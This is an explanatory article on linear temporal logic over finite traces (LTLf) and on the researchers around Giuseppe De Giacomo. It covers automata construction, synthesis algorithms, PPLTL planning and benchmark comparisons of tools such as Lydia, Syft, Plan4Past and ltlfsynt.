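# Giuseppe De Giacomo's students and collaborators, and the spread of LTLf methods in AI

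## Temporal logic on finite traces and the people around De Giacomo

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is a formal language for stating what should happen over a finite sequence of events. The owner of a bar might use it to require that a robot check a customer's age before serving alcohol. This condition concerns the order of events, so you can't tell from a single snapshot of the bar whether the robot met it. Once the condition is written as a formula, a program can check recorded behaviour against it, compute behaviour that satisfies it, or reward a learning agent for complying.

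LTLf descends from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. AI researchers borrowed LTL for planning, where a robot normally finishes its job, and often blurred the distinction between finite and infinite runs. In 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo, then at Sapienza University of Rome, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University explained how the two differ. A group around De Giacomo, first in Rome and later also in Oxford, has built algorithms and software on that theory ever since.

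De Giacomo's team bases the case for finite traces on how an agent should work. In *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, a project report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the team argues that an agent with a task should reason about its model of the world, compute a course of action, carry it out and then be ready for the next task. An agent whose task never ended would reason once and execute the result forever. That is acceptable when a human engineer does the reasoning at design time, but there is little point in giving a machine the ability to reason if it will use it only once.

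### The operators and what they mean

A trace is a finite, non-empty sequence of steps. Each step records which fluents are true at that moment. A fluent is a true-or-false fact about the world that can change from step to step. LTLf formulas are built from fluents using "not", "and" and a few operators about time. The table gives the meaning of each at step i of a trace with n steps, as defined in De Giacomo and Vardi's 2015 sequel, *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*.

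| Formula | True at step i when |
|---|---|
| a fluent, such as check | the fluent is true at step i |
| not φ | φ is false at step i |
| φ and ψ | φ and ψ are both true at step i |
| next φ | step i is not the last, and φ is true at step i+1 |
| weak next φ | step i is the last, or φ is true at step i+1 |
| φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j from i to n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j |
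| eventually φ | φ is true at some step from i to n |
| always φ | φ is true at every step from i to n |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 1. The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until". "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ", and "weak next φ" abbreviates "not next not φ". "Next" and "weak next" are equivalent on an infinite trace, because there is always another step, but they differ at the last step of a finite trace, where "next φ" is always false and "weak next φ" is always true.

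### What the 2013 paper established

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, began by showing that some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. "Always eventually φ" means that φ recurs forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last step. No later steps remain at that point, so "eventually φ" requires φ to hold there, and if it does, "eventually φ" is also true at every earlier step. "Eventually always φ" has the same meaning on a finite trace. An engineer who reuses the formula "always eventually at the charger" from the infinite setting is therefore asking only that the robot finish at its charger, and it may never go there before then. Formulas that nest the operators through an implication, such as "always (if request then eventually answer)", can still express more than a condition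 on the last step.

They then compared LTLf with older formalisms. It has exactly the same expressive power as first-order logic over finite ordered sequences and as star-free regular expressions, a restricted form of the patterns programmers use to search text. Full regular expressions can also express properties that no LTLf formula can, such as a trace having even length.

To close that gap, the two proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true when some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the regular expression ρ and leads to a step where φ holds. The formula [ρ]φ requires φ after every stretch that matches. "Eventually φ" becomes ⟨true\*⟩φ, where the star means "any number of times". The formula ⟨(true; true)\*⟩φ moves forward two steps at a time, so from step 1 it requires φ at some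 odd-numbered step, another condition that LTLf cannot express. Any LTLf formula can be translated into LDLf with only a linear increase in size.

The extra power does not raise the worst-case complexity. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both logics. This means a computer can do it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the formula, and the problem is as hard as any other in that class. For LTLf, De Giacomo and Vardi showed the hardness by writing a classical planning problem as a formula. One conjunct fixes the initial situation, others state each action's preconditions and effects and keep everything else unchanged, another allows exactly one action per step, and the last requires that the goal eventually hold. A plan exists exactly when some trace satisfies the conjunction.

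Much of this was not new, and the paper credits the earlier work. Others had already interpreted LTL over finite traces in planning and business-process work, the complexity results for LTL date from 1985, and the results on expressive power are older. De Giacomo and Vardi contributed LDLf with its reasoning method, and a clear account of a logic that people had been using loosely. A later author's use of LTL conditions over finite traces therefore doesn't by itself show their influence.

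### From a formula to an automaton

For every LTLf or LDLf formula, there is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, and nearly all of the group's later work depends on this fact. A DFA is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time. It moves to exactly one next state at each step and accepts the trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

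The construction tracks the requirements that the rest of the trace must meet. For example, "φ until ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ until ψ" is true at the next step. Reading a step therefore meets the requirement, carries it forward, or makes it impossible to meet. In 2015, De Giacomo and Vardi gave a rule of this kind for each operator and used the rules to build a nondeterministic automaton (NFA), which may have several possible moves at a step and accepts if any sequence of moves succeeds. Each state of the NFA is a set of outstanding requirements. The number of possible requirements, n, grows linearly with the size of the formula, and the NFA can have up to 2^n states.

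The next step is to make the NFA deterministic. The textbook method tracks every state the NFA could be in, so each DFA state is a set of NFA states and the bound rises to 2^(2^n), which is more than four billion for five obligations. Better algorithms cannot remove this worst case, because for some formulas even the smallest equivalent DFA is doubly exponential in the formula's size.

In practice, however, many instances turn out to be tractable, as Favorito (2022) notes in *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics*, whereas making an automaton deterministic is far harder in the infinite case. In one published example of the infinite case, an automaton with 9 states becomes one with 1,059,057. Favorito calls the translation to a DFA the foundational building block of the field. Researchers combine the DFA with a model of the world to plan, or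 with a learning problem so that the learner's state includes the relevant part of its history.

### Check before serving

The bar owner's rule is (not serve) until check. The fluent "check" is true at a step when the robot checks the customer's age, and "serve" is true when it serves alcohol. Under the rules above, there are three possible situations after any step, which are the states of the DFA: *waiting*, where the obligation is unchanged; *satisfied*, where the obligation has been met; and *failed*, where no continuation can meet it. The automaton starts in *waiting*, and only *satisfied* is accepting.

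| Current state | check true (serve true or false) | check false, serve false | check false, serve true |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | satisfied | waiting | failed |
| satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

Suppose the robot greets the customer, checks the customer's age and then serves. Neither fluent is true at the first step, so the automaton stays in *waiting*. The check moves it to *satisfied*, where it stays when the robot serves, so it accepts the trace. If the robot greets, serves and then checks, the automaton stays in *waiting* after the greeting and moves to *failed* when the robot serves. It stays in *failed* after the check, so it rejects the trace.

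Some of the formula's consequences may be unintended. A robot that greets the customer and then does nothing also breaks the rule, because "until" requires a check at some point, and the automaton ends in *waiting*, which is not an accepting state. An owner who is content with a robot that never serves can add "or always not serve", which makes *waiting* an accepting state too. The robot can check and serve at the same step, since "serve" need only be false at the steps before the check. After one check, the robot can serve any number of times, so the formula suits a single customer but works poorly for a whole evening.

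### The people

De Giacomo is now a professor of computer science at Oxford, according to the university's *Giuseppe De Giacomo* page, and held the European Research Council grant for WhiteMech (White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms) from 2019 to 2025. Five younger researchers recur in the work on LTLf: Marco Favorito, Francesco Fuggitti, Shufang Zhu, Antonio Di Stasio and Alessandro Ronca. Only Favorito and Fuggitti took their doctorates under De Giacomo, though people sometimes call all five De Giacomo's students.

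Favorito defended a thesis at Sapienza in September 2022, with the roboticist Luca Iocchi as co-advisor. It covers the construction of DFAs, synthesis (computing a strategy that makes a formula true whatever the environment does) and "restraining bolts", components that steer a learning agent by giving it extra reward. According to Favorito's *Curriculum Vitae*, De Giacomo had also supervised the master's thesis, and WhiteMech funded a research fellowship from December 2019 to August 2021. Since then, Favorito has worked as a researcher at the Bank of Italy on topics such as digital currencies and economic models, and joined the Italian delegation to a G7 working group on AI. Favorito has also continued to publish on LTLf, including a 2025 paper with Zhu.

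Fuggitti earned a doctorate under a joint agreement between Sapienza and York University in Toronto, where Yves Lespérance was the second supervisor. *Efficient Techniques for Automated Planning for Goals in Linear Temporal Logics* (Fuggitti, 2023) focuses on pure-past logic (PPLTL), which is used to express conditions by looking back from the end of the trace. Fuggitti's latest recorded post is a research fellowship in Rome, listed in an undated Sapienza University of Rome directory entry, *Francesco Fuggitti*.

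Zhu and Di Stasio came to the group through Vardi. Zhu completed a doctorate under Geguang Pu at East China Normal University in Shanghai in 2020 and, according to the University of Liverpool's *Dr Shufang Zhu* page, visited Vardi at Rice from August 2016 to February 2018. Zhu and colleagues had published a tool for LTLf synthesis by 2017, before Zhu joined WhiteMech. After a research post on the project in Oxford, Zhu became a lecturer at Liverpool.

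Di Stasio's CV lists a 2019 doctorate from Naples, supervised by Aniello Murano, and a stay at Rice that overlapped with Zhu's by about three months. Di Stasio had written a paper with De Giacomo as early as 2016. Di Stasio worked for WhiteMech in Rome from July 2020 and in Oxford from January 2023, then became a lecturer at City, University of London (now City St George's) in August 2024.

Ronca received a doctorate from Oxford in 2020 for work on reasoning over streams of data. The dblp page *Alessandro Ronca* gives Oxford as the current affiliation in June 2024 and Sapienza as a former one. It also lists joint papers with De Giacomo from 2020 onwards. The department's page at Sapienza University of Rome, *Alessandro Ronca*, lists Ronca as a member but gives no job title, so "collaborator" is the safest word.

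De Giacomo has had other doctoral students. Elena Umili, who combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, finished her doctorate at Sapienza in 2023, supervised by De Giacomo and co-supervised by Roberto Capobianco. She is an assistant professor there. Roberto Cipollone, as a doctoral candidate in the WhiteMech group, worked on reinforcement learning in settings where the past matters.

### What WhiteMech was for

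The project's stated aim was to build machines that program themselves. When something unexpected happens, such a machine computes a new course of action without an engineer having to rewrite its code. WhiteMech warns on its site that self-programming "carries significant risks". It proposes "white-box" machines, whose behaviour people can analyse and understand at any moment and which stay under human oversight. In CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, De Giacomo said that the black-box nature of generative AI holds back its use in safety-critical systems.

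Fuggitti's thesis opens in similar terms, with the challenge of letting AI systems act autonomously "while mitigating the risks that arise from granting such power", and lists "AI safety" among its keywords. These statements are about engineering. The applications WhiteMech names are factories, smart buildings and business processes, and its members' work on LTLf does not commit them to any view about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The white-box claim also has a practical limit. A person can read the three-state automaton for the bar but not one with a million states, and in that case only the formula stays intelligible.

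### Evidence of spread

Citation counts for WhiteMech papers, which De Giacomo has offered as a sign of outside interest, are weak evidence because they include the group's references to itself and count a passing mention the same as a method someone rebuilt. Three other kinds of evidence are stronger. People who move to new posts can bring the methods with them, as Zhu and Di Stasio may do in Liverpool and London, though a move does not prove that anyone there adopted them. Tools are better evidence when people outside the group run them, compare their own programs against them or rebuild them. The best evidence is a paper that adopts an idea specific to the group and was written by people who neither studied with De Giacomo, nor worked on WhiteMech, nor wrote the paper with someone who did. Because so much of LTLf predates 2013, that idea has to be something like LDLf or the restraining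 bolt to show clearly that the paper draws on the group's work.

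## Computing strategies that are guaranteed to satisfy a formula

A DFA is enough to check a finished trace, but a robot in a bar must choose its actions one at a time while customers and staff make their own choices. Synthesis computes a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever this environment does. Alonzo Church posed a version of the problem for digital circuits in 1957, Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied it for LTL in 1989, and De Giacomo and Vardi extended it to LTLf and LDLf in 2015.

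The fluents are divided into two sets, X and Y. At each step, the agent sets the truth values of the fluents in Y and the environment sets those in X. A strategy gives the agent's next choice for every possible history of the environment's choices. It is a winning strategy if, however the environment plays, the agent eventually reaches a step where the trace so far satisfies the formula, and can stop there. A formula is realisable if a winning strategy exists.

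### A game on the automaton

The DFA for the formula serves as the board of a game. Each round of choices moves play from one state to the next, and the agent wins on reaching an accepting state. To find the states from which the agent can force a win, De Giacomo and Vardi work backwards:

1. Win₀ is the set of accepting states.
2. Winᵢ₊₁ contains all of Winᵢ, plus every state where the agent has a choice of Y such that, for all choices of X, the next state is in Winᵢ.
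3. The computation stops when a round adds no new state.

The formula is realisable exactly when the initial state is in the final set. The same computation also gives the strategy. In a state added in round i+1, the agent makes a choice that leads into Winᵢ, so every step brings it closer to an accepting state.

Suppose a doorman, instead of the robot, checks ages in the bar. The environment now controls "check" and the robot controls only "serve". The rule is still (not serve) until check, and *satisfied* is the only accepting state, so Win₀ contains only *satisfied*. If the doorman doesn't check, play moves from *waiting* to *failed* when the robot serves and stays in *waiting* when it doesn't. The robot therefore can't force play from *waiting* into *satisfied*, and no move leads out of *failed*, so the first round adds no states and the computation ends. The goal is not realisable, since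 play starts in *waiting* and the doorman may never check. If the robot controlled both fluents, it could check at the first step, and the first round would add *waiting* to the winning set.

In this version of the game the agent chooses first, while in other versions it sees the environment's choice before it moves. The order does not matter for the doorman problem, but it does for a rule such as "serve if and only if check", which a robot can guarantee only if it sees the doorman's choice first.

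Solving the game takes time linear in the number of states. Building the DFA is the harder step and takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in doubly exponential time and is as hard as any other problem solvable within that limit. LTL synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so the advantage of finite traces is practical.

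### Assuming that somebody will check

The owner may know that the doorman always checks eventually. Adding "eventually check" as an environment assumption makes the goal realisable, because the robot is certain to satisfy the rule if it waits for the check before acting. If the doorman never checks, the robot waits forever and the guarantee no longer holds.

The assumption has to apply to the environment's endless behaviour, while the goal applies to a finite part of it. Writing the assumption into the formula, as "if eventually check, then (not serve) until check", and running ordinary LTLf synthesis doesn't work, because the agent decides when the trace ends. The robot can serve an unchecked customer at the first step and stop. On that one-step trace "eventually check" is false, so the implication is true and the robot's strategy counts as a success. Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith worked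 on this combination in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018), before De Giacomo's group published its main algorithms for it, and the group cites them on this point.

A second problem arises when the agent itself can break an assumption. If the owner assumed that nobody serves before midnight, the robot could break that assumption by serving at eleven, and would then no longer have to achieve its goal. A sensible assumption is one the environment can keep whatever the agent does.

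One way to solve the combined problem is to translate the goal into LTL and use a tool for infinite traces, but this requires the automata that LTLf was meant to avoid. In *LTLƒ Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions*, Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) showed how to avoid this for two simple kinds of assumption: that some condition recurs forever, or that it eventually holds for good. Later that year, in *Two-Stage Technique for LTLf Synthesis Under LTL Assumptions*, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues extended the approach to any LTL assumption.

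Their first stage ignores the assumption and solves the ordinary game on the DFA for the goal. If the agent can win from the initial state, no second stage is needed. Otherwise, the second stage deletes the winning states and any environment move that would let the agent reach one. It then builds an infinite-trace automaton for the assumption alone and checks whether the environment can satisfy the assumption while keeping play in the remaining states. If it can't, the agent wins. In the bar example, after *satisfied* is deleted, the doorman can keep play in *waiting* only by never checking. That violates the assumption, so the robot wins by holding back.

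De Giacomo and colleagues compared their program, 2SLS, with Strix, which had won the LTL track of the 2019 Synthesis Competition. The goals were conjunctions of requirements of the form "always (if p then eventually q)". Strix was slightly faster on small problems, but 2SLS was faster above eight conjuncts. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, Strix first timed out at 13 conjuncts and 2SLS at 17, a useful but modest gain. 2SLS timed out because constructing the DFA for the goal took too long.

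In a follow-up, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Trace and Generalized-Reactivity Specifications in Temporal Synthesis*, concentrated on assumptions of the form "if these conditions all recur forever, then so do those". Researchers in formal methods already had efficient ways to solve games with such conditions, and the team ran one of them on the automaton for the LTLf goal. It also added safety conditions, which forbid certain behaviour. Its example is a client opening an internet connection to a server:

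- The client's task is eventually to send a confirmation.
- The client may not confirm before the server has replied.
- The server may not reply before the client has sent a request.
- If the client keeps sending requests, the server keeps replying.

The server has to respect its safety condition forever, while the client has to do so only until its task is done. On a benchmark where a robot restocks factory workstations, Strix usually took about ten times as long as the team's program, GFSynth, and failed when there were five stations. On another, where a robot searches rooms along a hallway, GFSynth's running time grew linearly and Strix's grew exponentially. Both benchmarks were small, with at most five stations or four stretches of hallway, and GFSynth also failed when it could not build the automata.

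The doorman's "eventually check" is a reachability property, which means that some finite beginning of the trace satisfies an LTLf formula. A safety property requires every finite beginning to satisfy one. In *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties*, Aminof, De Giacomo, Di Stasio, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave an algorithm for each of the 12 ways of combining such properties in goals and assumptions. All the algorithms use only finite-trace automata, so the bar owner doesn't need infinite-trace automata. The worst-case complexity is still 2EXPTIME-complete for every combination.

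### Attacking the cost of the DFA

Zhu had faced the same bottleneck before joining De Giacomo. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) presented Syft, the first practical program for LTLf synthesis. The team, from East China Normal University and Rice, included Vardi but not De Giacomo. Syft numbers the states of the DFA in binary, so a million states need only 20 true-or-false variables. It stores the transitions as binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent a true-or-false function compactly by sharing identical parts. The backward computation then handles whole sets of states at once.

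To test Syft, Zhu and colleagues joined randomly chosen specifications from the LTL literature with "and". For formulas with five conjuncts, a version of Syft that listed every state began to fail on many problems at about 30 variables, whereas Syft itself could handle more than 40. Beyond 50, both usually failed because Mona, the 1990s program that supplied their automata, could not build the DFA. Zhu's team had also tried building DFAs with Spot, a French toolkit for temporal logic and automata, but dropped it because it could not handle more than four conjuncts.

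Later programs were designed to build the DFA with less computation, or to avoid building all of it. Lisa, which Vardi published with three colleagues in 2020, splits a formula wherever "and" joins its main parts, builds a small DFA for each part and combines the results. *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata*, by De Giacomo and Favorito, describes Lydia, which splits a formula into its smallest parts. For (not serve) until check, it starts with automata for "serve" and "check" and works up through "not" and "until". Lydia can shrink each intermediate automaton before using it in a larger one, which often keeps the sizes manageable. Favorito and De Giacomo (2021) reported that it was competitive with existing tools on LTLf and sometimes better. Lydia was also the first tool to turn LDLf formulas into DFAs, and Favorito made it available to Python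 programmers and through a website.

Cynthia (2022), by De Giacomo, Favorito, Zhu, Vardi and two others, instead searches forwards from the initial state, through a graph of "or" and "and" nodes. At an "or" node the agent needs only one choice that leads to success, while at an "and" node it must be able to succeed whatever the environment chooses. The search can stop as soon as it has determined whether the agent can succeed from the initial state, so it may never explore most of the DFA. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (2025) that Cynthia computes all the successors of a state together, using a relative of the binary decision diagram, while Favorito's Nike finds them one at a time with a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a Boolean formula.

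*LydiaSyft* (Favorito and Zhu, 2023) returned to the backward method and combined the two earlier programs, using Lydia to build the DFA and Syft to solve the game. Before either starts, LydiaSyft quickly tests whether a single step already decides the outcome. Favorito and Zhu entered it in the 2023 Synthesis Competition. Nike, Lisa and LydiaSyft took the top three places in the LTLf track that year and again in 2024.

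### What ltlfsynt changed

Spot, the toolkit that Zhu's team had set aside in 2017, now has its own LTLf synthesiser, ltlfsynt. Duret-Lutz and colleagues translate the formula directly into decision diagrams that share parts across all the DFA's states, and play the game on the nodes of those diagrams. The players therefore set one fluent at a time instead of choosing a full set of values at each step. ltlfsynt solves the game while building the diagrams and stops once the winner is clear.

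The paper compares it with earlier tools on 1,397 problems from the competition, with limits of 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The table shows how many problems each tool solved, for a selection of the tools.

| Tool | Games (120) | Patterns (40) | Random conjunctions (1,237) | All (1,397) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ltlfsynt | 99 | 40 | 1,235 | 1,374 |
| ltlfsynt without preprocessing | 97 | 40 | 1,150 | 1,287 |
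| Nike | 20 | 40 | 1,176 | 1,236 |
| Lisa | 34 | 37 | 1,137 | 1,208 |
| Lydia | 35 | 38 | 1,069 | 1,142 |
| LydiaSyft | 36 | 40 | 1,063 | 1,139 |
| Cynthia | 40 | 40 | 431 | 511 |

Random conjunctions dominate the totals because they make up nearly nine in ten of the problems. On those, Nike beats ltlfsynt when ltlfsynt's preprocessing is off. The preprocessing splits a specification into independent parts, which is often possible with randomly joined formulas, so a real specification might gain less. The games are the better test, and ltlfsynt solves more than twice as many of them as any earlier tool, with or without preprocessing. Cynthia comes last overall but is the best of the earlier tools on games. The memory limit probably hurt LydiaSyft, which ran out of memory on 207 problems and out of time on only 32.

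All these figures, including the speed record, are for deciding whether a formula is realisable. Running a robot also requires the strategy, and the manual page for Spot's *ltlfsynt* describes the part of the program that produces strategies as "highly experimental".

### Who took up synthesis

ltlfsynt is mixed evidence of spread. Alexandre Duret-Lutz and Nir Piterman, two of its five authors, come from outside the group, and Spot gives the method a home that doesn't depend on WhiteMech's funding. But the other three are Zhu, De Giacomo and Vardi, so the paper can't show strangers adopting the idea on their own.

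Much of the other tool-building has similar ties. *An On-the-Fly Synthesis Framework for LTL over Finite Traces*, by Xiao, Li and colleagues, comes mostly from researchers at East China Normal, but Zhu and Vardi are also co-authors. *DAG Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions* (2024) names Lisa and Lydia as the state of the art and aims to improve on their approach. One of its authors, Suguman Bansal, helped to write Lisa and published with De Giacomo, Di Stasio and Zhu in 2022. The top three in the competition came from the same circle. Teaching may widen that circle, as Di Stasio, Perelli and Zhu presented these methods in *Game-Theoretic Approach to Temporal Synthesis* (2024) at a European summer school in Athens.

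The clearest case of researchers outside De Giacomo's group taking up LTLf synthesis is the 2018 work by Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith. They credit De Giacomo and Vardi with introducing it, and they were extending it within three years. De Giacomo's group in turn built on their treatment of assumptions. It is harder to credit De Giacomo alone because Vardi co-wrote the founding theory, Syft, Lisa, Cynthia and the ltlfsynt paper, two of those five without De Giacomo.

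### Back to infinite traces

The group has recently extended its method to tasks that have no natural end. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), by De Giacomo, Vardi and two colleagues, keeps LTLf formulas for finite traces but adds ways to require that at least one, all, infinitely many, or all but finitely many of the finite beginnings of an infinite trace satisfy them. An engineer who wants a robot to keep returning to its charger can require that infinitely many beginnings end at the charger. LTLf+ can express everything that LTL can, yet a program can still build an ordinary DFA for each finite-trace formula inside it and handle the infinite part when solving the game.

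*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) deals with the part of LTLf+ that uses only "at least one" and "all". Piterman co-wrote both this paper and the ltlfsynt paper.

*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) drops a different restriction, that the agent knows its whole task at the start. New goals can arrive while the agent is already carrying out a strategy. For example, a robot halfway through a drinks order might be told to clear the tables as well. It then needs a new strategy that starts from its current situation and achieves both goals.

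## Planning for goals about a whole course of action

A planner works from a model of the world that lists the fluents, the initial state and the available actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. In classical planning every action has exactly one outcome, so a plan is a sequence of actions. The goal usually describes only the final state, such as one where every customer has a drink. The planner can stop at the first state that meets this description, however the robot got there.

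"Check before serving" is a different kind of goal because the final state doesn't show whether the robot followed the rule. Planning researchers call a condition on the whole sequence of states a temporally extended goal. To pursue one, a planner has to keep some record of the past, and the practical question is how large that record must be.

Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza were planning for temporal-logic goals in the 1990s, before De Giacomo's group worked on the problem. In 2006, Jorge Baier and Sheila McIlraith used automata to turn such goals into problems for ordinary planners. PDDL3, the third version of the standard language for describing planning problems, added operators such as "sometime before". Researchers also had to decide what a formula designed for infinite traces means when a plan ends. In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum studied a common answer,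 which is to treat the last state as if it repeats forever. If a robot is serving at the last step, "next serve" is true there under this interpretation but false in LTLf.

### When an action can have several outcomes

Suppose the robot's scanner sometimes fails to read an identity card. In FOND planning, the planner knows each action's possible outcomes but can't choose which one occurs, and the robot always sees the result. A strong solution reaches the goal whatever the outcomes. A strong-cyclic solution is guaranteed to do so only if the environment is fair, meaning roughly that an action repeated forever in the same state will produce each of its outcomes again and again. Rescanning the card until it works is a strong-cyclic solution but not a strong one.

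De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, solved the strong case by turning the model and the formula into DFAs, taking their product and solving the game used in synthesis on it. The formula's automaton has to be deterministic because a robot choosing between an NFA's possible moves would need to know the future. If the environment chose instead, it could keep the automaton from accepting even when the robot had achieved its goal.

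They also separated the difficulty due to the domain from the difficulty due to the goal formula, which earlier results had not done. For both kinds of solution, the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain, so exponential time is enough, but 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formula, like synthesis. The distinction is useful because domains are typically large and goals small. A final-state goal needs no memory, since the robot can choose each action from the current state alone, but De Giacomo and Rubin showed that a strategy for an LTLf goal may need memory doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

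Alberto Camacho, McIlraith and three colleagues published a working method for the fair case in 2017. De Giacomo and Rubin say it provided better algorithms than synthesis on infinite traces did. In later experiments, De Giacomo's group compared its own work mainly against the method's program, LTLFOND2FOND.

### Stating the rule backwards

Fuggitti's main contribution was to make pure-past logic, PPLTL, practical for planning. In PPLTL, "yesterday φ" means that φ was true at the previous step, so it is always false at the first step. "φ since ψ" means that ψ was true now or at an earlier step, and φ has been true at every step after that. The abbreviation "once φ" means that φ is true now or was true earlier, and "historically φ" means that φ has been true at every step so far. A trace satisfies a PPLTL formula when the formula is true at the trace's last step.

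The bar owner's rule becomes a statement that a check has happened and every serving came at or after a check. As a formula, this is "once check, and historically (if serve then once check)". It accepts exactly the same traces as "(not serve) until check".

A planner can track the rule with two extra true-or-false variables. One records whether a check happened at any earlier step, and the other whether the robot served somebody unchecked at any of those steps. These variables and what happens at the current step determine whether the rule is satisfied.

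| Plan so far | Earlier check? | Earlier unchecked serving? | Rule satisfied now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| greet | no | no | no |
| greet, check | no | no | yes |
| greet, check, serve | yes | no | yes |
| greet, serve | no | no | no |
| greet, serve, check | no | yes | no |

The same method works for every PPLTL formula because "φ since ψ" is true now exactly when ψ is true now, or when φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous step. The planner therefore has to remember one true-or-false value for each "yesterday" and each "since". "Once" and "historically" are both built from "since", so each needs one value too. Five such values have only 32 combinations, far below the doubly exponential bound for LTLf. The method doesn't work for LTLf because the truth of its formulas depends on steps that haven't happened yet.

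| Goal | Classical planning | FOND, in the domain | FOND, in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| LTLf | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| PPLTL | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

### The reduction to standard planning

De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, turned this observation into a translation that hands the whole problem to an ordinary planner:

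1. Add a fluent for each "yesterday" and "since" in the goal, and set all of them to false in the initial state.
2. Add derived predicates, which are rules that work out further facts from the current state. They compute whether each part of the formula is true now.
3. Give every action the same extra effects, which copy the relevant values into the new fluents for the next step.
4. Replace the goal with a single condition, that the derived predicate for the whole formula is true.

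The number of new fluents grows linearly with the size of the formula, and the size of the new problem is polynomial in the size of the original. The translation adds no actions, so in classical planning any plan for the new problem is already a plan for the original. The proof is by induction on the length of the trace and the structure of the formula.

PPLTL dates from 1985. In the 1990s, Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove used it to define rewards, with a tracking method that De Giacomo and colleagues call very similar to their own. The 2022 paper added a correctness proof, which the earlier work lacked, and a tool called Plan4Past.

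### How well it performs

The 2022 experiments compared Plan4Past with LTLFOND2FOND and the group's own FOND4LTLf, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. FOND4LTLf comes from a 2018 master's thesis under De Giacomo. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (Fuggitti, 2020) is an extract from that thesis. FOND4LTLf builds the goal's automaton with Fuggitti's tool LTLf2DFA and then writes the automaton into the planning problem.

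On the two deterministic domains, stacking blocks and carrying passengers in a lift, both rival tools timed out on much smaller formulas than Plan4Past did. The results were less clear on the nondeterministic domains. When block-stacking was unreliable, Plan4Past scaled much better than LTLFOND2FOND but was only competitive with FOND4LTLf, and when the task was driving with tyres that may go flat, every tool solved few problems. The paper's summary that Plan4Past did significantly better "in virtually all cases" overstates these results.

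Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*. Three of them, Luigi Bonassi, Alfonso Gerevini and Enrico Scala, were from the University of Brescia. The paper compared Plan4Past with two translations of LTLf goals: Exp, from Baier and McIlraith's 2006 work, and Poly, which Jorge Torres and Baier published in 2015. They ran the same classical planner, LAMA, on the output of all three, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The table shows the number of problems solved.

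| Domain | Problems | Plan4Past | Exp | Poly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers (collecting data on a planet) | 47 | 40 | 28 | 13 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 36 | 36 | 9 | 16 |
| Openstacks (making and shipping orders) | 40 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Elevator (carrying passengers) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| All | 152 | 122 | 80 | 48 |

Plan4Past solved 42 more problems than Exp, with 27 of that lead coming from Blocksworld. The results also depend on the choice of goals. Torres and Baier had written the goals for 32 of the problems. Plan4Past and Poly both solved all of these, but Plan4Past was much faster, averaging 1.4 seconds in Blocksworld against 20.4 for Poly and 13.1 for Exp. Poly was slow because about 94% of the actions in its plans only updated its automaton. For the other 120 problems, Bonassi and colleagues wrote new goals in PPLTL and translated them into LTLf for the other planners.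 Even there, on the problems that both solved, Exp was slightly faster than Plan4Past in Elevator and took 24 seconds in Rovers to Plan4Past's 35.

In *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals*, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) compared Plan4Past with an older tool, LTLFOND2FOND, on 333 nondeterministic planning problems. Using the same planner, PRP, Plan4Past solved 252 and LTLFOND2FOND solved 166. LTLFOND2FOND often did better on easy problems, and Plan4Past took the lead only after about 30 seconds. LTLFOND2FOND also did better when a long formula had a very small automaton, as with "eventually finish at least one of these tasks", because Plan4Past works from the formula as written and can't take advantage of its simple meaning.

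PRP doesn't support derived predicates, so the team wrote a version of the translation without them. PRP also performed poorly on that version until the team moved the updates into an extra bookkeeping action before every real one. The best FOND planning results came from this modified version, which gave up one of the translation's advantages.

### What PPLTL costs

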